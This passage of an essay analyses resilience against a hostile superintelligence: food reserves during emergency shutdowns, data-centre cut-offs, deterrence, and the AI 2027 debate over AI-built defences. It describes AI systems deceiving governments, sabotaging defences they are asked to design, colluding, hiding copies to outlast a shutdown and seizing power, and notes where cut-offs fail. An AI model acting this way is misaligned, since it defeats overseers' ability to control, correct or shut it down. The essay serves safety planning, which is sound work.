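The true losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no usable data on seed supplies or on whether farmers could learn to work without machines. They also assumed that some transport would continue. In their model, rice grows better without pesticides. This result looks wrong, and they think it may reflect poor or badly aligned data.

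Countries that import food would also suffer from other countries' bad harvests. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) took the 2022 trade in the same four crops and cut each country's exports by the percentage its yields would fall once stocks had run out. In this model, most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their imports.

That is a minimum, because the model leaves out export bans and the loss of transport. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 60 and exports 40. If its harvest falls by 30 per cent, the model reduces its exports to 28 tonnes. A government that fed its own people first would export only 10.

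Jehn and colleagues also removed countries from the network one at a time. When they chose countries at random, the network weakened slowly. When they chose the most active exporters, it collapsed after they had removed 10 to 20 per cent of them. The second result is more relevant to a superintelligence, which, unlike a storm, would choose its targets.

### Whether there would be enough to eat

The modern record has no precedent for a fall of 35 to 48 per cent in all four crops. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, found that worldwide crop production rarely fell by more than 5 per cent between 1961 and 2023, although production in the typical country fell by about 30 per cent in its worst year.

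Half a harvest could still feed many people if they ate the maize and soya that now go to farm animals. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. Its companion study, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), finds that nearly everyone could also have water, sanitation, shelter and basic medicine in the short and medium term.

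The better-known work in this field concerns the loss of farms, whereas an emergency shutdown would leave the farms and disable the power stations. Denkenberger and Pearce (2015), in *Feeding Everyone*, considered catastrophes that kill crops or block the sun. They proposed growing mushrooms on wood, extracting food from leaves and raising bacteria on natural gas, and calculated how quickly each source could grow. They estimated that humanity could eat this way for five years if infrastructure, trade and cooperation largely survived. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) likewise considers an America that has lost its farms but kept its power stations. Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled*, combined the two disasters over ten years and still thought that feeding everyone was possible.

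"Possible" here means that people could produce enough food if they organised themselves well; a city could still be without food in the third week. Many of these studies also share authors linked to one group, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent teams would. The field is so young that Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) were still calling for it to be founded as a discipline in *It's Time to Consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, which lists AI among the possible causes of such a failure.

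*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to a shutdown, and it covers food delivery as well as farming. The researchers linked the power grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce in a single model, and checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They found that fair distribution might prevent famine after a cyberattack on the American grid. They also found that famine could be widespread if the grid took a year to recover from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electrical equipment. The risk of famine therefore depends heavily on how long a shutdown lasts and whether people share food.

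### Reserves and deliveries

Governments plan for emergencies much shorter than a year. In March 2025 the European Commission encouraged households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours, and Sweden's civil-defence brochure asks people to prepare for a week. Switzerland requires companies to hold enough staple foods to cover three to four months of normal demand. Moersdorf and colleagues put the world's food reserves at four to seven months, but families can't use grain stored hundreds of kilometres away unless it can be delivered.

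How long a reserve lasts depends on how much people eat and how much food still arrives:

days of food = reserve in days ÷ (ration − continuing deliveries)

During an emergency shutdown, a way of delivering food without computers can extend a town's supply more than doubling its reserve would. Suppose a town has 30 days of food and everyone eats 80 per cent of the usual amount. With no deliveries, the food would last about 38 days. Doubling the reserve would extend that to 75 days. If drivers could keep delivering 60 per cent of the usual amount, the original reserve would last 150 days.

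Supplying food during an emergency shutdown is hard to improvise. In June 2025, United Natural Foods, a grocery distributor that supplies more than 30,000 locations in North America, found an intruder in its network and took some of its own systems offline to contain the attack. Shelves emptied at some shops within days, although the shops had power and the roads were open. The company needed about three weeks to restore its main ordering and invoicing systems. This shutdown was small, and shops could get through it partly by buying from other suppliers.

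Outside help also mattered when Spain and Portugal lost almost all their mainland electricity on 28 April 2025. Spain had restored most of its supply by the next morning, partly with power from France and Morocco. In a worldwide shutdown, no neighbour would have power to send. George Franco, a retired US Army officer, points out in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that America usually sends emergency crews from unaffected regions to the one in trouble, which doesn't work if every region is in trouble at once. He recommends local stockpiles and the military practice of having three fallbacks for anything essential. A wholesaler that takes orders online could fall back on the telephone, then on radio, then on a printed list of what each shop usually sells.

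### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher argues that preparations like these would reduce the danger from AI as well as the suffering in a shutdown. He distinguishes two kinds of resilience. The first keeps recovery possible after people lose control of an AI system, which is the purpose of his rule about robot permissions. The second lets people live through the measures they would take to regain control. He thinks food is probably the easiest place to make progress on the second kind because researchers have already done much of the groundwork, but he says no state has acted on it.

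He sorts those measures by how much disruption they would cause. The mildest affect at most one data centre. Stronger ones shut down many data centres or parts of the internet. The most drastic switch off power and production across whole regions, which he expects would endanger billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care.

He argues that preparation reduces the harm a shutdown would do, that leaders who expect less harm are more willing to order one in time, and that a hostile AI system that expects a prompt shutdown has less reason to think it will succeed.

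The food research gives the first step some support if the interruption lasts days or weeks, but much less if it lasts a year. Nobody could promise that it would be short. Gruetzemacher stresses that people shouldn't restore the systems until they have removed the threat, or they will face it again. Food therefore has to last longer than the search for the superintelligence. Otherwise, a superintelligence with hidden copies could wait until hunger forced people to turn everything back on.

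### Whether leaders would act sooner

A simple rule shows why the harm matters. Leaders should order a shutdown when:

chance that a takeover is under way × deaths a shutdown would prevent > deaths it would cause

Suppose a shutdown would prevent 500 million deaths if the threat were real, but would itself cause 100 million. Leaders would need to be at least 20 per cent sure that the threat was real to justify the shutdown. If preparation cut the deaths from the shutdown to 10 million, 2 per cent would be enough. If their confidence started at 1 per cent and doubled every day, prepared leaders would act after one day and unprepared leaders after more than four.

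Acting at a lower probability means more false alarms. Leaders who acted on a 2 per cent chance that the threat was real would be wrong 49 times in 50, and each mistake would kill 10 million people. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before anyone switches off power on a large scale, but admits that such confidence is unlikely to come quickly. Making shutdowns less deadly would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but leaders would still have to choose between acting early and waiting to be more confident.

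Real leaders may not reason this way. The best evidence on how they might behave comes from RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which describes a two-hour exercise run four times with different players, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible, but a week later in the scenario the players learned that it was uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

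In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected systems and disconnect critical infrastructure, but doubted that the United States could carry out a widespread shutdown. They didn't know which systems to unplug first, or how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. They asked for plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on residents, and for backup systems for finance, food and health care. This fits Gruetzemacher's view that fear of the side effects holds leaders back.

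Besides fearing side effects, the players disagreed about whom to blame. This mattered because they would need to confront China if it was behind the attack, but work with it if a rogue AI was responsible. A country with full granaries would face the same uncertainty. Some of the actions they considered were also far more destructive than a planned shutdown. Their ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could cause the kind of long blackout that Blouin and colleagues associate with famine.

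The exercise can't show whether preparation makes leaders act sooner, because no group of players had a well-prepared country to compare with an unprepared one. Smith and colleagues suggest that later runs might include better-protected infrastructure. That would test the second step fairly directly, although it is much easier to risk millions of lives in an exercise than in reality.

### Whether a superintelligence would be deterred

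Gruetzemacher offers no data for the third step, and it is hard to see where any would come from. The logic resembles ordinary deterrence. Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 10. It does better to attack if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If that chance starts at 50 per cent, preparations that cut it to 5 per cent would change the system's decision, but a cut to 20 per cent would not.

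The calculation changes if a system expects its owners to replace it soon. Cooperation may then be worth 0 to it, the same as a failed attack, so even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth taking. Food reserves can't make cooperation more attractive, though they can make an attack less likely to succeed.

A superintelligence would also be difficult to bluff. It might work out that a reserve existed only on paper, or that a particular president would never order a shutdown. Real preparations should help deter a superintelligence that judges its chances well, but only if it knows about them, and defenders may want to keep their plans secret. A government could publish the size of its grain stocks without revealing who controls access to the data centres.

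Even a machine that took the threat seriously might change its plan instead of giving it up. It could spoil the reserves first, or persuade officials that the alarm was false. Gruetzemacher also points out that deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. For those he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too quickly. Deterrence may therefore be a bonus, but a government would be unwise to rely on it and build fewer grain stores.

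### A grid that is hard to switch off

Some ways of protecting people would also protect a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher wants more redundancy in the power supply, so that fewer people suffer in an emergency, and he wants humans to be able to shut down all large-scale generation quickly by physical means. He doesn't discuss how these aims conflict, since a grid with spare lines and generators supplies data centres as reliably as hospitals.

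Switching off the grid is also a poor way to stop a data centre. Most large ones have batteries and diesel generators, so a general blackout would cut power to homes immediately but leave the computers running until the generators ran out of fuel. A useful cut-off has to sit between the computers and all their sources of power, including the generators, and staff should be able to open it by hand. Gruetzemacher says that an emergency circuit-breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised, and a cut-off for computing could follow the same rule.

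During a shutdown, hospitals, waterworks and flour mills would need their own power, which could come from generators and stored fuel that don't depend on the main grid or any outside network. Keeping the generators small would provide some protection, because a superintelligence couldn't use them to operate on a huge scale. A pumping station might need 300 kilowatts, while a large data centre can use a thousand times as much. But 300 kilowatts could still power about 30 of the servers that companies use for AI, enough to keep a copy of a large model running, so small generators wouldn't guarantee that the superintelligence had gone.

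Separate cut-offs for data centres would also do less harm if someone misused them. Tricking engineers into opening every switch in a national grid could cause a catastrophe, while tricking them into disconnecting data centres would cause a week of heavy financial losses, provided food deliveries and hospitals could manage without those data centres. At present many couldn't, so the cut-offs and low-technology fallbacks are needed together.

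The design works best if people know where the AI is running. If it has spread to phones and office computers, closing data centres won't be enough, and leaders may have to disconnect networks as well. Gruetzemacher suggests that a rogue system might stay contained even if power returned, as long as networks and consumer devices remained disconnected. Mills, pumps and refrigerators could then run again, though deliveries would still depend on the printed lists for a while.

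People would eventually want to restore their networks after a shutdown. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the damage had already come close to ending civilisation. As an alternative, he considers sending another AI to hunt for the first, but warns that it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target to be effective.

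## Whether defences built with AI can keep pace

People could use AI to strengthen their defences long before the last resort of hunting one AI with another. It could help them design air filters, check a power station's software or warn an official about a forged message. If the progress that produced a hostile superintelligence also produced much better protection, it would be misleading to imagine the superintelligence attacking the infrastructure of 2026.

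Much of the argument about whether defences built with AI can keep pace concerns *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. They later said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### A scenario in which humanity loses

In one of the scenario's two endings, humanity loses. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds an AI that secretly designs its successor to serve its own interests. The successor becomes superintelligent, wins the government's trust and directs a military build-up. A Chinese company's AI does much the same in Beijing.

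In 2029 the two AIs propose replacing themselves with a single system, Consensus-1, and tell both governments that it will want both countries to flourish. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and it has no rival. Its robot economy expands until people are in the way. In mid-2030 it kills most of them with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, and drones kill the survivors.

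### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the Ethereum blockchain, accepts most of this scenario for the sake of argument but disputes the AI's easy victory at the end. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, ultraviolet lamps and filters in our buildings.

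He begins with disease, guessing that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening their immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied, these make an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

That is right only near the top of his range. The usual estimate is that a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 brings this down to one or fewer, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease would still spread. An engineered disease might also be more contagious than measles.

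Buterin argues that an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. He thinks a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't claim that people would win it.

He says these defences can work only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once, and people still want to defend themselves.

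He is optimistic about defending against hacking because a developer with a very capable AI could find the flaws in a program before releasing it. His evidence that error rates are falling is weak, since it comes from a survey he had a chatbot compile. He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the survey. *AI 2027* imagines a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep us alive, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario supposes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure code is impossible, but it doesn't show that the copies would be working for the defenders.

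Buterin proposes protecting people from manipulation by giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Anyone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have an adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader. He doubts that everyone could have one within a few years, but thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

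### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack quickly enough. But his scenario has no friendly superintelligence. Nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and he imagines the leading companies taking over their competitors or driving them out of business, so loyal AI advisers would arrive too late, if at all.

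He adds that surviving an attack is different from winning a war. France might protect its power grid against superintelligent hacking and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. By 2029, Consensus-1 already controls most of what matters. Better air filters might keep people alive under its rule without giving them back any power.

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski points out that the defensive technology in this scenario would come from AI, and that the best AIs would all be allied with the attacker. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or make it badly. A city might fit an AI-designed sensor in every building without knowing that the sensors ignored one kind of microbe.

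Tom Davidson, co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, replies that such sabotage could expose the AIs. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence against it and could retrain it. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, because the AI could work visibly on many impressive defences and neglect only the few that would stop it, and experts would disagree about whether the omissions were suspicious. The test also can't reveal a missing defence that no human expert would think of.

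The disagreement is therefore about who has capable AI and whether they can trust it. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another, but he expects a company that took the time to make its AI trustworthy to fall more than three months behind. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would matter little, because building the physical means for a takeover would take years.

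In 2024, Buterin told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between them stays the same. A lead becomes dangerous if the growth rate keeps rising, he said, because the leader pulls away, and a sudden leap would be worse still. For example, if abilities double every six months, an AI with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. Such an advantage would help it find flaws that the defenders' AI had missed, but it wouldn't speed up construction as much, because concrete still takes time to set. So Kokotajlo's worry seems better founded for hacking, and Davidson's reply is more convincing for factories.

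The real AI race has been less one-sided than the one in the scenario. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later piece on LessWrong, contrasts OpenBrain's dominance with the state of the industry at the start of 2026. In AISI's hacking tests, the leading companies were also close together, and the best open models were only months behind. Buterin thinks defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one AI gets far ahead of the rest, so by his reasoning this is encouraging. He therefore wants capable AI to be widely available, but he does not want to speed up the most advanced systems.

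Having several superintelligences would not help much if all were hostile. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thinks they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answers that one of them might do better by informing on the others, since people could offer it a reward backed by law. Finnveden agrees that people should try this, but thinks people probably wouldn't offer a large share of all future resources even if that would prevent a takeover. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face cooperated despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. But they all belonged to one company, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what rival systems would do.

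Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes a "mutually suspicious" network of defences whose parts watch one another, so that if one goes rogue, the others can overpower it. This would avoid a single point of failure unless the parts colluded. The proposal also concedes that monitoring small-scale biotechnology might require almost unimaginable surveillance.

Buterin would rather society mostly try to become harder to hurt ("armor the sheep") than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo also prefers such defences where they are feasible, but points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers, because we can't all wear body armour. He thinks the best protection against superintelligence is to ensure that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy, and he favours international regulation of their development. In July 2026 his group published Plan A, which Astral Codex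 Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list rather than another prediction.

Demski's objection largely doesn't apply to defences that people can check without an AI. An engineer can choose a small chemical pump and measure its output unaided, whereas a vaccine that only an AI understands is harder to check. Defences built with AI also look more promising against the weaker of the two threats described in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that is superhuman in some area, such as hacking, but lacks deep strategic foresight. Such an AI is less likely to have spent years corrupting the tools that defenders would use against it.

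### Whether attack or defence gains more

Defenders with AI they can trust, about as good as the attacker's, might still lose if the same progress in AI helped attackers more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict.

One of their models concerns *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, and that finding a flaw doesn't make the other side more likely to find the same one. The expected number of zero days is:

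zero days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table gives the results for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally well.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who is running out of flaws to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of invasions. An attacker can go around half a wall but not a complete one. In 1940, Germany exploited a gap in France's fortifications along the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been one reason for that gap.

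This supports Buterin's hope for very secure software, even against a much stronger attacker. An attacker that finds all 100 flaws has 50 zero days if the defender has found 50, and none if the defender has found them all. But it still has one if the defender has found 99, and one may be enough. The model also assumes that both sides are searching for the same 100 flaws. A superintelligence might invent a kind of attack that nobody had thought of, and the defender would then have searched for only some of the flaws.

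Similar tools could help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that if both sides' search tools are highly optimised, they might find many of the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows. They therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching uncertain.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, more investment is sure to favour the defence eventually if defenders can cover every point of attack and if covering a point stops an attack there. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the first condition, because interceptors miss and can get in one another's way. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, about a quarter of the missiles get through. The ship therefore takes more hits as both sides spend more, from about 5 when 20 missiles are fired to about 500 when 2,000 are fired.

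Garfinkel and Dafoe leave deception and attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result bears on only one of Buterin's three kinds of defence. The outlook for biology is worse. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction AI that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Buterin's air filters avoid part of this problem because they don't have to be designed for a particular agent.

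Even in computer security, there may be no single answer to whether defences built with AI can keep pace with attacks. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the balance between offence and defence can refer to the difficulty of an attack, the damage it does or its use for coercion, among other things. The paper recommends working to favour defence whatever the current balance.

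Defenders also have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the practical relevance of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies spending money on defence. The technology for a defence can also exist for some time before anyone uses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

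### From finding a flaw to repairing it

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. In practice, the manufacturer has to write a repair and every owner has to install it. Microsoft released a repair for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The attack that paralysed Maersk in June also used the flaw, along with other methods.

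Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a repair became available to fix half of the security flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8 per cent were still open after a year.

Industrial equipment can take much longer to fix. In July 2019, the security company Armis disclosed 11 flaws in VxWorks, an operating system used in industrial controllers and medical devices. In December 2020, it reported that 97 per cent of the affected industrial devices still hadn't received the fix. Armis sells security products for such equipment, and the figure is several years old. But many reasons for delay remain, such as the difficulty of stopping a plant that has to run all the time.

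AI can speed up the search for flaws much more easily than the maintenance shutdowns needed to install repairs. If an AI finds 100 flaws a month in a utility's equipment and its engineers can install 20 repairs, the backlog grows by 80 a month. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the new software with the old to see what changed. A utility that installs repairs slowly might therefore become less safe for a time because defenders elsewhere have become better at finding flaws. Early access to AI models helps defenders only if they can also install the resulting repairs.

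It may be better to design systems that need fewer repairs. In May 2026, Vitalik Buterin responded to the claim that AI's skill at finding bugs would make secure code impossible. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he suggested dividing systems into highly secure cores that engineers have mathematically verified and less important parts that run in isolation. In a waterworks, the core might be a small program that stops the chemical pump whenever the water stops flowing. The billing software would run separately, so a flaw in it could wait for the next scheduled update.

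### Fifty thousand utilities

Suppose a country has 50,000 separate utilities, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of having a gap that would let an attacker kill people. On average, 50 utilities would have such a gap. If the gaps were independent, the chance that no utility had one would be less than one in a billion billion. For that chance to be even, each utility would have to reduce its chance of having a gap to about one in 72,000.

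An attacker still has to use a gap before anyone stops it. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach is very sensitive to how quickly defenders detect an attack compared with how quickly the attacker gets past each defence. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an attacker has to get past five defences, and detection is typically three times as fast as getting past each one. If both happen at random at constant rates, the attacker has a one-in-four chance of getting past each defence undetected:

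chance of passing all five = (1 ÷ (1 + 3))⁵ = 0.1 per cent

An attacker who tried this at all 50,000 utilities would succeed at about 49. If AI doubled only the attacker's speed, that number would rise to about 512. If AI doubled only the speed of detection, it would fall to about three. If AI doubled both, it would stay at about 49. But defenders can also slow an attack, for instance by requiring a person to approve a risky action or by locking an account after several failed attempts.

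Separate breaches at 50 water utilities would be terrible for the towns affected, but the rest of the country could send water, equipment and repair crews. If each utility served 6,000 people, 300,000 of the country's 300 million people would need help. A flaw shared by all 50,000 utilities could affect everyone at once, leaving no unaffected towns to send help.

The next table compares equipment of different designs, assuming that each design has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw and that the designs are equally common and fail independently.

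| Number of designs | Chance that at least one has a fatal flaw | Utilities exposed by each flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 500 |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 1 |

The average number of exposed utilities is 50 in every row. Diversity makes a national disaster less likely but a small one more likely. This is worthwhile if losing 5,000 utilities at once is more than a hundred times as bad as losing 50, which could easily be true if repair crews and spare parts run out.

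Diversity matters more against a superintelligence, which would probably have much better odds than 0.1 per cent. Suppose it has an even chance of finding a fatal flaw in any one design. If every utility uses the same design, it has an even chance of being able to attack them all. If the utilities use ten different designs, it can attack half of them on average, but its chance of being able to attack them all is only about one in a thousand. If its chance of finding a flaw in each design is 90 per cent, its chance of being able to attack every utility rises to 35 per cent.

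Ten designs also need ten sets of spare parts, and engineers have less time to check each design. If putting all the checking into one design made a flaw a hundred times less likely, a country that standardised would be safer from ordinary attackers. A mixture may work better, with a few carefully verified programs backed up by physical limits, such as float switches, that fail for different reasons from the software.

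The designs also need to differ in their internal components and software. Ten brands of controller that all ran VxWorks could have had the same flaws in 2019. Manufacturers that use AI to write their software could create the same problem, especially if, as Demski suggests, competing AI companies use similar training methods and data. Ten AIs might then overlook the same mistake, and one hostile AI might put the same hidden weakness into all ten products. A utility that buys a second brand as a safeguard therefore needs to know which components the two brands share and which AI wrote or checked the software in each.
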